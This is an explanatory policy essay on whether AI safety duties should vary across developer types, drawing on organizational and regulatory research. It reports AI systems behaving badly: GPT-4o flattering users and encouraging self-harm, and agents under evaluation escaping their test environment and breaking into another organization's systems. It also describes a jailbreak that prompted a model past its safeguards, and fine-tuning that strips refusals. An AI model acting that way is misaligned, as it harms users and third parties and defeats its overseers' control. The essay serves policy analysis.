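# Should AI safety obligations differ for open-weight developers, startups, state labs and incumbents?

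## Four kinds of AI developer and the safety duties asked of them

AI safety obligations are AI developers' duties to prevent or limit serious harm from their models. For example, a developer may have to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, block people who misuse it, or report accidents. Some of these duties come from law and others from developers' public promises. The people who drafted them mostly had in mind a few large companies that keep their models on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Many other developers publish their models for anyone to download, have very few staff, or belong to a government.

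Policymakers have not settled how far safety duties should vary between the four kinds of developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposite options for downloadable models: special requirements, such as more rigorous testing before release, or special exemptions, such as relief from reporting rules. Policymakers face similar choices for small firms and state laboratories.

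### What a developer can still do after release

What a model has learned sits in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A developer that keeps the weights to itself has a closed model. One that puts them online has an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. (Many people say "open source", but that term properly also covers the training code and data, which most developers hold back.)

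*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading over 3 million times a month. OpenAI cannot take back those copies, even if it publishes a better successor.

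A case from June 2026 shows the options a closed developer has. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt it past its safeguards so that it identified software vulnerabilities. On June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a US government order to cut off access for all foreign nationals. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone. It then trained a new filter that, by its own account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and it restored the model on July 1. The new filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

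Anthropic maintained that the danger had been small because weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in making it. Even if it was a false alarm, the off switch worked, and the company could use the pause to fix the fault for every user at once.

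None of this works on a downloaded model. A filter is a separate program that runs alongside the model, so whoever runs the model can leave it out. The developer can train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, but users can train the refusals away, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models altered in this way. Nobody can watch all the computers on which copies run. Websites that host models, such as Hugging Face, can delete a dangerous one, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for casual wrongdoers, though not for motivated ones who find a copy elsewhere. Open-weight developers do not dispute that release is irreversible. Thinking Machines Lab, a US startup, called it that in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026).

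Openness also brings benefits that a closed model cannot match. Outside researchers can examine the model directly, organizations with sensitive data can run it on their own premises, and developers with little money can build on it. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities. If that is right, an ability that a closed model's filter blocks today will be available for download within months.

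### The developers

An incumbent is a large, established developer with high revenue and its own safety staff, usually selling access to closed models. Anthropic and OpenAI are the clearest examples. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. A developer can only do this if it has enough staff to reassign. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI could keep selling its other models in the meantime.

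Open-weight developers publish their models' weights. Most of the capable ones are Chinese, and Hedlin names Z.AI's GLM 5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 as current models.

A startup is a young developer with few staff and little revenue, though it may be well funded. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in its seed round at a valuation of $12 billion, according to 董's *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型* on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn. A firm can therefore be small by headcount or sales but large by the money it can spend on computing.

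A state lab is a laboratory that a government owns, runs or directs. Examples include the US Department of Energy's national laboratories and the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. In August 2026 the department launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative, in which companies, national laboratories and universities are to build open-weight models for scientific research, according to DeepTech's *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段，能源部牵头打造“创世纪”开放科学大模型* (2026). The initiative is part of a wider programme, which the department describes in *The Genesis Mission* (2025) as a national initiative to build a scientific platform.

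Private companies under state influence are not state labs, because they still have their own owners. That was true of Anthropic after the order of June 12, and of OpenAI after the Trump administration asked it later that month to restrict its GPT-5.6 Sol model. OpenAI met the request by serving only government-approved customers for a time, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

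The four labels overlap a good deal because they mix three variables: how big the developer is, how it releases its models, and who owns it. Thinking Machines is a startup and an open-weight developer. OpenAI is an incumbent that has published some weights, Alibaba is a very large company that publishes many, and the Genesis models will be state-backed and open-weight.

Confusing a developer's size with how it releases its models can easily lead to a bad rule. Suppose a law exempts "open-weight startups" from monitoring their users because monitoring is expensive. That exemption should end once the firm can afford it. But if the reason is that nobody can monitor a downloaded model, the firm's wealth is irrelevant, and a large open-weight developer like Alibaba needs the same exemption. A poor startup that runs a closed model on its own servers can monitor its users if it can pay for the work.

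Release also comes in degrees. Bengio and colleagues list several levels of access between a model that outsiders cannot use and one whose weights, data and code are all public: using the model through an app, using it through code, and retraining it on the developer's servers. A developer can open a model in stages. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights last, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote jointly with the Chinese social enterprise Concordia AI. A developer can also offer two kinds of access at once. Thinking Machines offers its Inkling model both as a download and through its own service, so it can see what people do with the model on the service but not what they do with downloaded copies.

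### Terms that recur in the rules

Inkling, which Thinking Machines published in July 2026, can illustrate most of the remaining terms. The model has 975 billion parameters (*Inkling*, 2026). For practical purposes, parameters are the same as weights.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it as

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens,

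where a token is a short piece of text or other data. Inkling uses 41 billion of its parameters for any one token, and its main training run covered 45 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (41 × 10⁹) × (45 × 10¹²), or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The attraction for lawmakers is that a developer can work the number out before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour or abilities. A law firm might use it to make a model better at drafting contracts, while someone else might use it to remove the model's refusals. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Inkling is at least a partial example of this, since Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to improve it after the main training run, according to 董. The estimate above excludes the compute used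 for Kimi K2.5, which is one reason to treat training compute as a rough guide to ability.

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack. Testers can examine a closed model as customers will use it, with its filters on. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should instead be tested for how much dangerous capability a well-resourced team could get out of it by fine-tuning the weights.

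A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it tests for severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a limit. These frameworks vary a lot in quality. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found in *Beyond the Binary* that the French developer Mistral had published only a framework for moderating inputs, with no further capability testing. Meta had a full framework but had released its most advanced open-weight models without any public assessment against it.

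### Eight safeguards and what they depend on

A safeguard is any practice or technical measure meant to prevent or limit harm from a model. Eight safeguards appear repeatedly in laws and safety frameworks.

| Safeguard | What it involves | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Testing for dangerous abilities | Skilled testers, deep access to the model, and time before release |
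| Misuse filters and account monitoring | Blocking harmful requests and banning abusive users | Every request passing through servers that the developer controls |
| Security of weights | Keeping thieves and spies from copying the model | Weights that are still secret, and money to guard them |
| Incident reporting | Telling an authority or the public about failures and misuse | Someone who can see the incident and someone who acts on the report |
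| Independent audit | An outsider checking the developer's practices and claims | Access, a standard to judge by, and an auditor the developer cannot control |
| Separation of safety staff from product staff | Giving the decision on risk to people who do not answer for sales | Enough staff to separate, and leaders who accept a "no" |
| Whistleblower protection | Shielding staff who disclose dangers or wrongdoing | A safe recipient for the disclosure and a penalty for retaliation |
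| Withdrawal of a model | Switching off or rolling back a dangerous version | Control over every running copy |

Closed developers base much of their case for safety on misuse filters. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' requests to the main model and its outputs, and block anything that looks dangerous. For Fable 5, blocked requests go to a less capable model. Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who tricks them slightly still gets nothing useful for an attack. The company does not think it can make any model completely immune to such tricks, so it looks for new ones and retrains the classifiers, which is ongoing work that needs a permanent staff.

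Some developers can meet the needs in the right-hand column more easily than others. Filters, secrecy and withdrawal all require control of the weights, so they stop working once the weights are published, whatever the developer's budget. A developer that plans a staged release must still guard the weights until the last stage. Separating safety staff from product staff depends on headcount, so a firm of ten people can find it hard even if it never publishes its weights. State ownership helps with security because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, private developers lack the classified intelligence about threats that governments have. It may be a disadvantage for audits and whistleblowing, because the natural outside authority for a company is a government, and a state lab already belongs to one.

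### Who is covered, what they must achieve, and how

People debating whether duties should be "the same" tend to conflate three questions: which developers and models a rule covers, what outcome it requires, and what method it requires. A government can hold one of these constant and vary the others.

Whether a duty applies to a developer or model depends on a trigger, which might be training compute, the number of users, tested capability or, as in some US state laws on frontier models, the developer's revenue. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises lawmakers to decide what a policy should achieve before choosing the threshold. A debate that starts with whether to exempt startups gets this order backwards. The report also advises lawmakers to be ready to replace the measure itself when it stops tracking what they care about.

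Tse and colleagues treat outcomes, methods and triggers separately. They keep the outcomes that an existing framework for frontier models treats as unacceptable, such as severe biological or cyber harm, and apply them unchanged to open-weight models. They replace the methods, because identity checks and filtered access depend on the developer still controlling the model. They also move the trigger, arguing that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of tested capability because its developer has fewer ways to contain it later. There is no single answer to whether these changes make the developer's duties lighter or heavier. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose models takes a related approach. Özcan and colleagues describe it as covering both open and closed models, while steering open-weight developers towards safeguards before release and clear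 documentation, since these developers cannot easily monitor misuse afterwards.

The distinction also resolves some apparent disagreements. Anthropic wants strong rules "applied equally across frontier model developers". Hedlin expects open-weight models to need a different regulatory regime, because users can modify the weights and developers cannot recall them. These positions are compatible if Anthropic is making a claim about coverage, since Hedlin's is mostly about method. They conflict if Anthropic means that every developer should run the same classifiers.

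A rule that specifies only an outcome can still exclude some developers. For example, a rule requiring every developer to be able to stop all use of its model within a day names no technique, but no open-weight developer could comply. People who think recall is essential for the most dangerous models will accept this result and say that such models should stay closed. Others will object that recall is only one way to limit harm, and that the rule prescribes a closed company's method instead of the goal.

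## What organizational contingency theory predicts about safety practice

Early management writers mostly thought that one way of organizing work could suit everybody. In *The short and glorious history of organizational theory*, the sociologist Charles Perrow (1973) lists some of their advice: plan ahead, keep records, write down policies, and let no manager supervise more than about six people. He grants that the advice worked for growing firms, which had few models to copy beyond the railroads, the military and the Catholic Church.

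Contingency theory, which British and American researchers developed from the 1950s on, holds that an organization performs well when its structure fits its contingencies, such as its size, its technology and how fast its market changes. Structure here means how an organization divides its work, who makes the decisions, and how much it puts in writing. The theory therefore denies that any one structure is best. If the theory is right, a safety practice that works in a company of five thousand people may do little in a company of twenty, even if the smaller company takes it seriously.

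### The founding studies

Joan Woodward studied 100 manufacturing firms in South Essex, England, in the 1950s. Across the whole sample, following the classical advice did not distinguish the successful firms from the rest. She then sorted the firms by production technology into those that made single items or small batches to order, those that mass-produced goods, and those that ran continuous processes such as oil refining. According to the reference article *Joan Woodward*, firms that made single items had the fewest levels of management, process firms had the most, and supervisors in mass production had charge of larger groups than supervisors elsewhere. The successful firms of each type shared a particular structure, so the right number of people per supervisor depended on how the firm made its goods.

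Tom Burns and G. M. Stalker studied the pace of change in about twenty British firms, several of them Scottish engineering companies trying to get into electronics. *The Management of Innovation* (1961) describes two kinds of firm. A mechanistic firm has fixed jobs, written procedures and instructions that come down from the top. In an organic firm, people redefine their jobs as problems come up and consult whoever knows most, regardless of rank. Mechanistic firms suited stable products and markets, while organic firms coped better with constant change. Some mechanistic firms reacted to the new technology by adding committees and liaison officers to the old hierarchy, which did not help much.

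Lawrence and Lorsch (1967), in *Organization and environment*, compared ten American firms that made plastics, packaged food or containers. They measured how far departments differed in their goals, time horizons and ways of working (differentiation) and how well they worked together (integration). Research chemists, for instance, might think in years and sales staff in weeks. According to Buteau's *Lessons from Paul R. Lawrence and Jay W. Lorsch*, the best plastics firms faced an uncertain market and were high in both differentiation and integration, while successful container firms had a steadier market and less differentiation. Departments that differ widely need people to settle their disputes, and in the more successful firms these people owed their influence more to their knowledge than to their rank.

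In *The Context of Organization Structures*, Pugh, Hickson and colleagues (1969), part of the Aston group at the University of Aston in Birmingham, used seven features of an organization's situation to predict the structure of 46 organizations in the English Midlands: origin and history, ownership and control, size, charter (roughly, its purpose), technology, location, and dependence on other organizations. Size and technology together had a correlation of 0.75 with the "structuring of activities", which means specialized roles and standard written procedures. Dependence and location together had the same correlation with the concentration of authority. Each pair of features therefore accounts for a little over half of the variation in that sample (0.75 squared is about 0.56). A replication on nine manufacturers by Hinings et al. also found that formal rules went with size and centralized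 authority with dependence on other organizations.

The Aston result is probably the most useful one for AI because it distinguishes having many rules from centralizing decisions, both of which people call "bureaucracy". In a related paper, Pugh, Hickson and colleagues concluded that the idea of a single bureaucratic type was no longer useful. A large company can have many rules and still let its departments make their own decisions. A small subsidiary may need its parent's permission for everything, even if it has hardly any rules.

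These studies are old, mostly small, and mostly about factories. The Aston correlations measure structure rather than performance, so they show that large organizations usually have more formal rules, but not that they need them. The evidence that fit improves results comes from Woodward, Burns and Stalker, and Lawrence and Lorsch, who studied only ten firms.

### Objections, and what "fit" leaves out

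Claudia Bird Schoonhoven (1981), in *Problems with Contingency Theory*, complained that the theory's supporters used "fit" without saying what relationship they meant. For example, the claim that uncertain conditions call for fewer rules could mean that each extra rule does a bit more harm as uncertainty rises. It could also mean that each level of uncertainty has an ideal number of rules, and that a firm does worse with more or fewer. Researchers need different statistical tests for these two interpretations. Schoonhoven's own data, from hospital operating rooms, showed that the effect of a structural feature could change direction as uncertainty rose, which the usual tests would miss. In practice, if nobody defines fit in advance, a developer can claim that any duty it dislikes does not fit.

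John Child (1972) objected that the theory leaves managers too little freedom. They choose their markets and technology, and they decide what level of performance is good enough, so a profitable firm can tolerate a poor fit for years. Child's point applies to open-weight models because developers choose whether to publish their weights. A startup can make that decision next week, though it cannot hire 500 people that quickly. A lawmaker who treats open release as a fixed circumstance, like headcount, overlooks this choice.

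Other sociologists doubted that fit explains structure at all. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell (1983) argued that organizations in the same field become alike because of legal pressure, because they copy one another when they are unsure what to do, and because they hire people with the same training. A copied practice can earn a firm legitimacy even if it does nothing. *Approaching Emergent Risks* (2024), a study of how financial firms manage the risks of the AI they use, compares the two views. Contingency theory suggests that the firms' risk frameworks will diverge, while institutional theory, DiMaggio and Powell's view, suggests that they will converge. So when a startup publishes a safety framework much like Anthropic's, it may have found that the framework works, or it may want to look respectable to investors.

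Lex Donaldson has been the theory's most persistent defender. In *Strategy and Structural Adjustment to Regain Fit and Performance*, Donaldson (1987) followed firms over time and found that when a firm diversifies into new products, its old structure no longer fits, its performance drops, and it reorganizes and recovers. This cycle gives "fit" consequences that researchers can check. Donaldson also found little sign that firms often change their strategy to suit their structure, which in part answers Child. On the copying argument, Managing Research Library's *Contingency theory* records his dismay at theories that treat managers as Machiavellians or lemmings.

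Donaldson's cycle starts only when performance drops, which makes it a poor fit for AI safety. A developer that organizes its sales department poorly will soon see the effect in its revenue, but it may see no effect from poorly organized safety work for years if the harm is rare or other people bear it. The firm then has no pressure to reorganize, and copying may well explain more of what developers do than contingency theory does. *Central Perspectives and Debates in Organization Theory* (Astley and Van de Ven, 1983) recommends keeping rival theories and studying the tensions between them. On that approach, copying might explain which safeguards developers adopt, while contingency theory explains which of them work.

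The founding studies judged success by the firm's own results, such as profit and growth. A structure can fit perfectly by that standard and still endanger the public. A startup with no written rules, a founder who decides everything and a new release every fortnight might be close to the ideal organic firm. The theory can help a regulator guess which practices will work inside which organization, but not decide how much risk the organization may impose on outsiders. If a duty fits small firms badly, that is a reason to look for another way to meet it, but dropping it requires a separate justification.

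### Two schools on accidents

Perrow studied safety directly in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote partly in response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He sorted technologies by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators cannot foresee or understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly sets off the next and leaves little time to step in. Perrow argued that a system with both features will eventually have a serious accident, even with good staff. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes, however, that he attributed other disasters to serious failures of management.

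Perrow's argument is a contingency theory in which no structure fits the most dangerous systems. Complex systems need decentralized control, because the people nearest a fault have to work out what is happening, but tightly coupled systems need centralized control, because everyone has to carry out a rehearsed response at once. An organization cannot fully do both. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) applies this argument to AI and adds that giving AI components a broader role makes the accidents Perrow describes more frequent, because the system becomes harder for its operators to understand.

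Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues thought this too pessimistic. According to Thomas Dietterich's *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), they studied how nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electrical grid avoid accidents, and called such organizations high-reliability organizations. Staff there worry constantly about failure, distrust simple explanations, watch front-line work closely, and practise improvising so they can recover from surprises. In an emergency, the person who knows most takes over, whatever their rank.

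The two schools give conflicting advice. High-reliability researchers favor backups and overlapping checks, while Perrow thought every added safety device was one more part that could interact with the others. The researchers also think an organization can keep a strict hierarchy on normal days and hand control to experts in an emergency, which Perrow doubted. They would train the crew to manage a dangerous technology, but he would sometimes give up the technology. An AI laboratory that follows the high-reliability school would add a second monitoring system, while one that follows Perrow would reconsider connecting the model to so many tools.

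Contingency theory suggests a reason for caution about the optimistic view. Aircraft carriers and power stations run similar equipment for years, so crews can rehearse, whereas a leading AI developer replaces its main product every few months. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recommends high-reliability habits to AI developers but warns that they are not a complete solution, because the risks are new. Reliability also differs from safety. Many software companies set an "error budget", a planned allowance of failures, and keep releasing updates until they have used it up. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) contrasts this with safety engineering, which tries to avoid certain losses entirely. An error budget makes sense for ten-minute website outages but not for help with a biological weapon.

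*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies this research to the leading AI laboratories. The "normalization of deviance" is a slow drift in which people come to treat a departure from safety norms as normal because nothing has gone wrong yet. The term comes from the study of the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. NASA's engineers had seen damage to the shuttle's seals on earlier flights, and every safe landing made the next launch easier to approve. Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of drift: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, organizational divisions that keep information from the people who could act on it, and regulators who lose their independence. They think all four are present in AI, even in companies hardly more than a decade old, and that a laboratory could complete all its safety processes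 and still drift.

The paper therefore calls for safety staff who can delay or stop a release and whom managers under pressure to ship cannot overrule. Its three cases (*Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX) explain how drift works but, as the paper acknowledges, cannot show how often drift ends in disaster, because all three did. NASA and Boeing were also very large. In a company of ten, everybody probably hears about a worrying test result the same afternoon, so blocked information should be less of a problem. But the pressure to ship may be worse, because one missed release could put the company out of business.

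### When to prescribe technology, results or management

A regulator who accepts that firms differ still has to write one rulebook. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguish three kinds of rule. A technology rule specifies the equipment or method a firm must use. A performance rule sets a result and leaves the method to the firm. A management rule requires the firm to study its own risks, plan for them and, usually, follow the plan.

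Their choice between the three depends on how similar the firms are, both to each other and over time, and how cheaply the government can measure the result it cares about. If the firms are alike and their technology is stable, the regulator can find one good method and require it. If the result is easy to measure, a performance rule is usually better, since each firm can find its own cheapest way to achieve it. Management rules have the strongest case when firms vary a lot and the result is hard to measure, because the firm then knows far more than the government about what could go wrong.

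Meat inspection is one example. Inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. Since 1996 the US Department of Agriculture has required meat plants to identify the hazards at each stage of processing, choose the points at which they can control them, set limits, and keep records that inspectors can check. The plants do not need approval in advance. After a 1984 accident at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, the US also adopted management rules for hazardous chemicals. One of these rules now covers both drug factories and public sewage works.

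AI seems to belong with these cases because developers vary in size, release model and ownership, their methods change every year, and nobody can count the disasters that a safeguard prevented. That favours rules that require a safety framework over rules that prescribe its contents. Coglianese and Lazer add that this approach works only if the regulator can get firms to take the planning seriously and then act on it. Firms that see no benefit in a costly plan will probably not carry it out.

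Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested whether such rules work. In the 1990s, 14 US states began to require factories to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals. Bennear used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare how releases changed in plants with and without a planning requirement. Comparing changes instead of levels accounts for the fact that some plants were always dirtier than others. Releases fell further in the plants that had to plan, and those plants were more likely to cut pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, put the extra reduction at nearly 60,000 pounds. This is striking because some of the laws were weak; Massachusetts, for example, did not require plants to follow their plans.

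This result warrants caution, partly because plants report their own releases, and only above certain amounts. Stavins and Miller (2004), in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on the project behind Bennear's study, estimate that up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts may come from plants dropping below the reporting threshold. Coglianese and Nash also describe weaker results elsewhere, such as a voluntary programme for metal finishers in which many of the improvements had happened before the programme began. They worry that some firms will make only a token effort, and they doubt that small and medium-sized firms can match what large multinationals do with management systems.

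Bennear could test these rules because someone was counting pounds of chemicals, but severe AI risks have no comparable measure. That is much of the reason for choosing management rules, and it also means a regulator could use such rules for years without learning whether they work.

### Predictions for AI developers

Nobody seems to have tested whether the classic findings about size, technology and dependence hold for AI developers. Barkett and colleagues come closest, but they draw on accident research. The predictions below are therefore inferences. A "no" means the theory gives no reason for the duty to vary with that feature.

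| Safeguard | Should it vary with size? | With release model? | With ownership? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Only in who does it: own staff or hired testers | Yes, open-weight tests should include fine-tuning | No |
| Misuse filters and account monitoring | In staffing, which should follow the number of users | Yes, they work only on the developer's own service | No |
| Security of weights | No, it should follow what the model can do | Yes, it ends at publication | In access to government intelligence |
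| Incident reporting | Only in the amount of paperwork | In who sees the incident | In who receives the report |
| Independent audit | No | In what the auditor examines | Yes, the auditor must be outside the owner's control |
| Separation of safety staff | Yes | No | Yes, if the owner can overrule them |
| Whistleblower protection | No | No | In who receives the disclosure |
| Withdrawal of a model | No | Yes | No |

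The clearest effect of size should be on how well separate safety departments work. Mintzberg (1980) sorted organizations into five basic types in *Structure in fives*. A young, small firm usually has the type he called a simple structure, in which the boss supervises everyone directly. A safety officer in such a firm reports to the founder, who also wants to release the product, and a grander title does little to change that. An outside tester, or a director with a right to see the results, could provide the independence that the firm cannot create itself. Startups should therefore benefit less from copying a large laboratory's organization chart than from arranging an outside check. The prediction would be wrong if small developers with formal safety departments caught as many problems as large developers do.

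Woodward's work suggests that open-weight developers should spend relatively more on testing and less on monitoring, whatever their size. A closed model is a bit like a refinery, which runs day and night while staff watch it and step in when something goes wrong. Publishing weights is more like delivering a finished machine, so all the checking has to happen before delivery. The difference would shrink if safeguards built into the weights could survive fine-tuning.

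Closed models also have a weakness in terms of what Perrow calls coupling, because a bad update reaches every user at once, as OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o did. Downloaded copies of an open-weight model do not all change together.

The Aston finding about dependence is the relevant one for state labs. A ministry that controls a lab's money and permissions will probably also decide what the lab releases. The lab's safety staff can object, but they cannot stop a project the ministry wants, so an effective check has to come from outside that chain of command. The same reasoning applies to a private startup with one dominant investor, which suggests that dependence matters more than state ownership. Evidence that internal safety offices at state labs regularly halt projects over the owner's objections would count against this argument.

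Some duties should hardly vary between developers. How dangerous a model is depends on what it can do and how people can use it, not on how many people its developer employs. Testing can be hazardous too. Barkett and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into another organization's systems. A small developer running similar agents would need to contain them just as well. Developers of every size should therefore have a duty to test, to report failures and to protect people who object. A whistleblower in a firm of eight has no real anonymity, so protection against retaliation matters at least as much there as in a large one.

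Finally, the right kind of rule may differ between safeguards. A regulator can send a standard set of harmful requests to a closed model and measure how many its filters block, so a performance rule is feasible. Closed developers guard their weights in fairly similar ways, so some specific security requirements might work for them. For deciding whether a new model is safe enough to release, regulators have no such test and developers' practices differ, so a management rule looks like the best of the three. If Coglianese and Nash are right about small firms, it will also produce the most empty paperwork among startups.

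## The case for the same duties at the same capability

Supporters of equal duties argue that safety duties exist to protect outsiders, so they should depend on how much damage a model can do to them. If criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer just as much whether the developer is a company of five thousand people, a company of twenty or a government laboratory, and whether or not it published the weights.

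The argument for the same duties at the same capability is strongest for severe misuse, where one person with one copy of a model may be enough to cause the harm. It is weaker for harms that grow with the number of users, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to roll back a GPT-4o update. For those harms, it makes sense to base duties on the number of users as well as capability.

Equal duties also give firms less reason to reorganize to avoid regulation. If a law covers only developers with high revenue, a large company could train its models in a research subsidiary that sells nothing. Lawmakers can count the revenue of the whole corporate group, but then they also need rules for joint ventures and licensing deals. If a law exempts open-weight models, a developer can escape it by publishing the weights, which it cannot undo. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess,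 2026) reports that the Trump administration's safety review of new frontier models leaves out open-weight models from US companies. That review is voluntary, so developers don't need to publish weights to avoid it, but a mandatory review with the same exemption would give them a reason to do so.

### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic has made the most detailed proposals along these lines. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments should regulate frontier models roughly as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified outside body would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if it judged the risk unacceptable. Anthropic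 had previously focused on transparency laws because Amodei thought detailed rules written too early would miss the most important risks.

In the accompanying *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) spells out the duties. Developers would publish a safety framework and follow it, issue a risk report every six months, report critical incidents within 15 days, and regularly let an independent evaluator examine their most capable models. The duties apply to a developer if

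training compute > 10²⁵ FLOP, and

annual AI revenue > $500 million or annual AI research spending > $1 billion.

None of these numbers measures capability. The framework would hold covered models of equivalent capability to the same standards, but a developer below the financial thresholds would have no duties under it, however capable its model. Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls. A year earlier, Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested a revenue cut-off of only about $100 million, so the company's proposals have become more lenient toward smaller firms.

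Amodei went further in a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026. US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models, and many technology companies had signed a letter defending open weights. Amodei opposed the ban and called instead for mandatory safety testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed", with less capable models exempt. The tests would cover cyber and biological risks and whether the model behaves as its developer intended. He thinks test results, rather than assumptions, should settle whether open-weight models are riskier. He also thinks testing has to be global to work, and that China might agree to it because biological weapons threaten China too.

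The June framework would exempt a startup with a very capable model and little money, but the July statement would subject it to tests. This difference is easy to overlook because the July statement gives models from startups and academia as examples of less capable ones.

Neither version deals well with state labs. A government laboratory has no sales, so only the spending threshold would cover it, and tests before release don't apply to a model that is never released. Amodei himself worries that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret for its army and security services.

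Critics have accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business. Amodei replies that Anthropic has never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argues that banning US businesses from using open-weight models would shield American AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

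This answers the charge about a ban well, but it doesn't remove the broader suspicion. Amodei also supports tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which would both slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But the June framework exempts many smaller rivals, and its fines grow with global revenue, so Anthropic would have a lot to lose under its own rules.

Anthropic is not alone in this view. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules triggered by capability, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported the same month that Senate negotiators wanted a power to stop dangerous releases. OpenAI's support does little to answer the charge of commercial self-interest, since it also sells access to closed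 models. Evidence from people who do not sell models is a more useful check on the facts behind the argument.

### How far open-weight models trail

The case for basing duties on capability rather than size depends on whether open-weight or small developers can also build dangerous AI. If only a few rich companies with closed models could build it, a capability rule and a size rule would cover the same firms, and the choice between them would hardly matter.

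In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones at cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks, from some that a data analyst might manage to some that need an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. For each open-weight model, AISI looked for closed models that did about equally well and counted the months between the release dates. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February.

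AISI also let the models attack simulated company networks. One, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert around 20 hours. On this longer test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. This is where the estimate of four to seven months comes from. For open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

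Other organizations get similar results. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks (CAISI, 2026). In May, CAISI had put another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind on overall capability. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up once the closed model is no longer significantly better. The average lag is six months if the open-weight model has to score higher outright. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds an estimate for cyber capabilities from October.

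| Source | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
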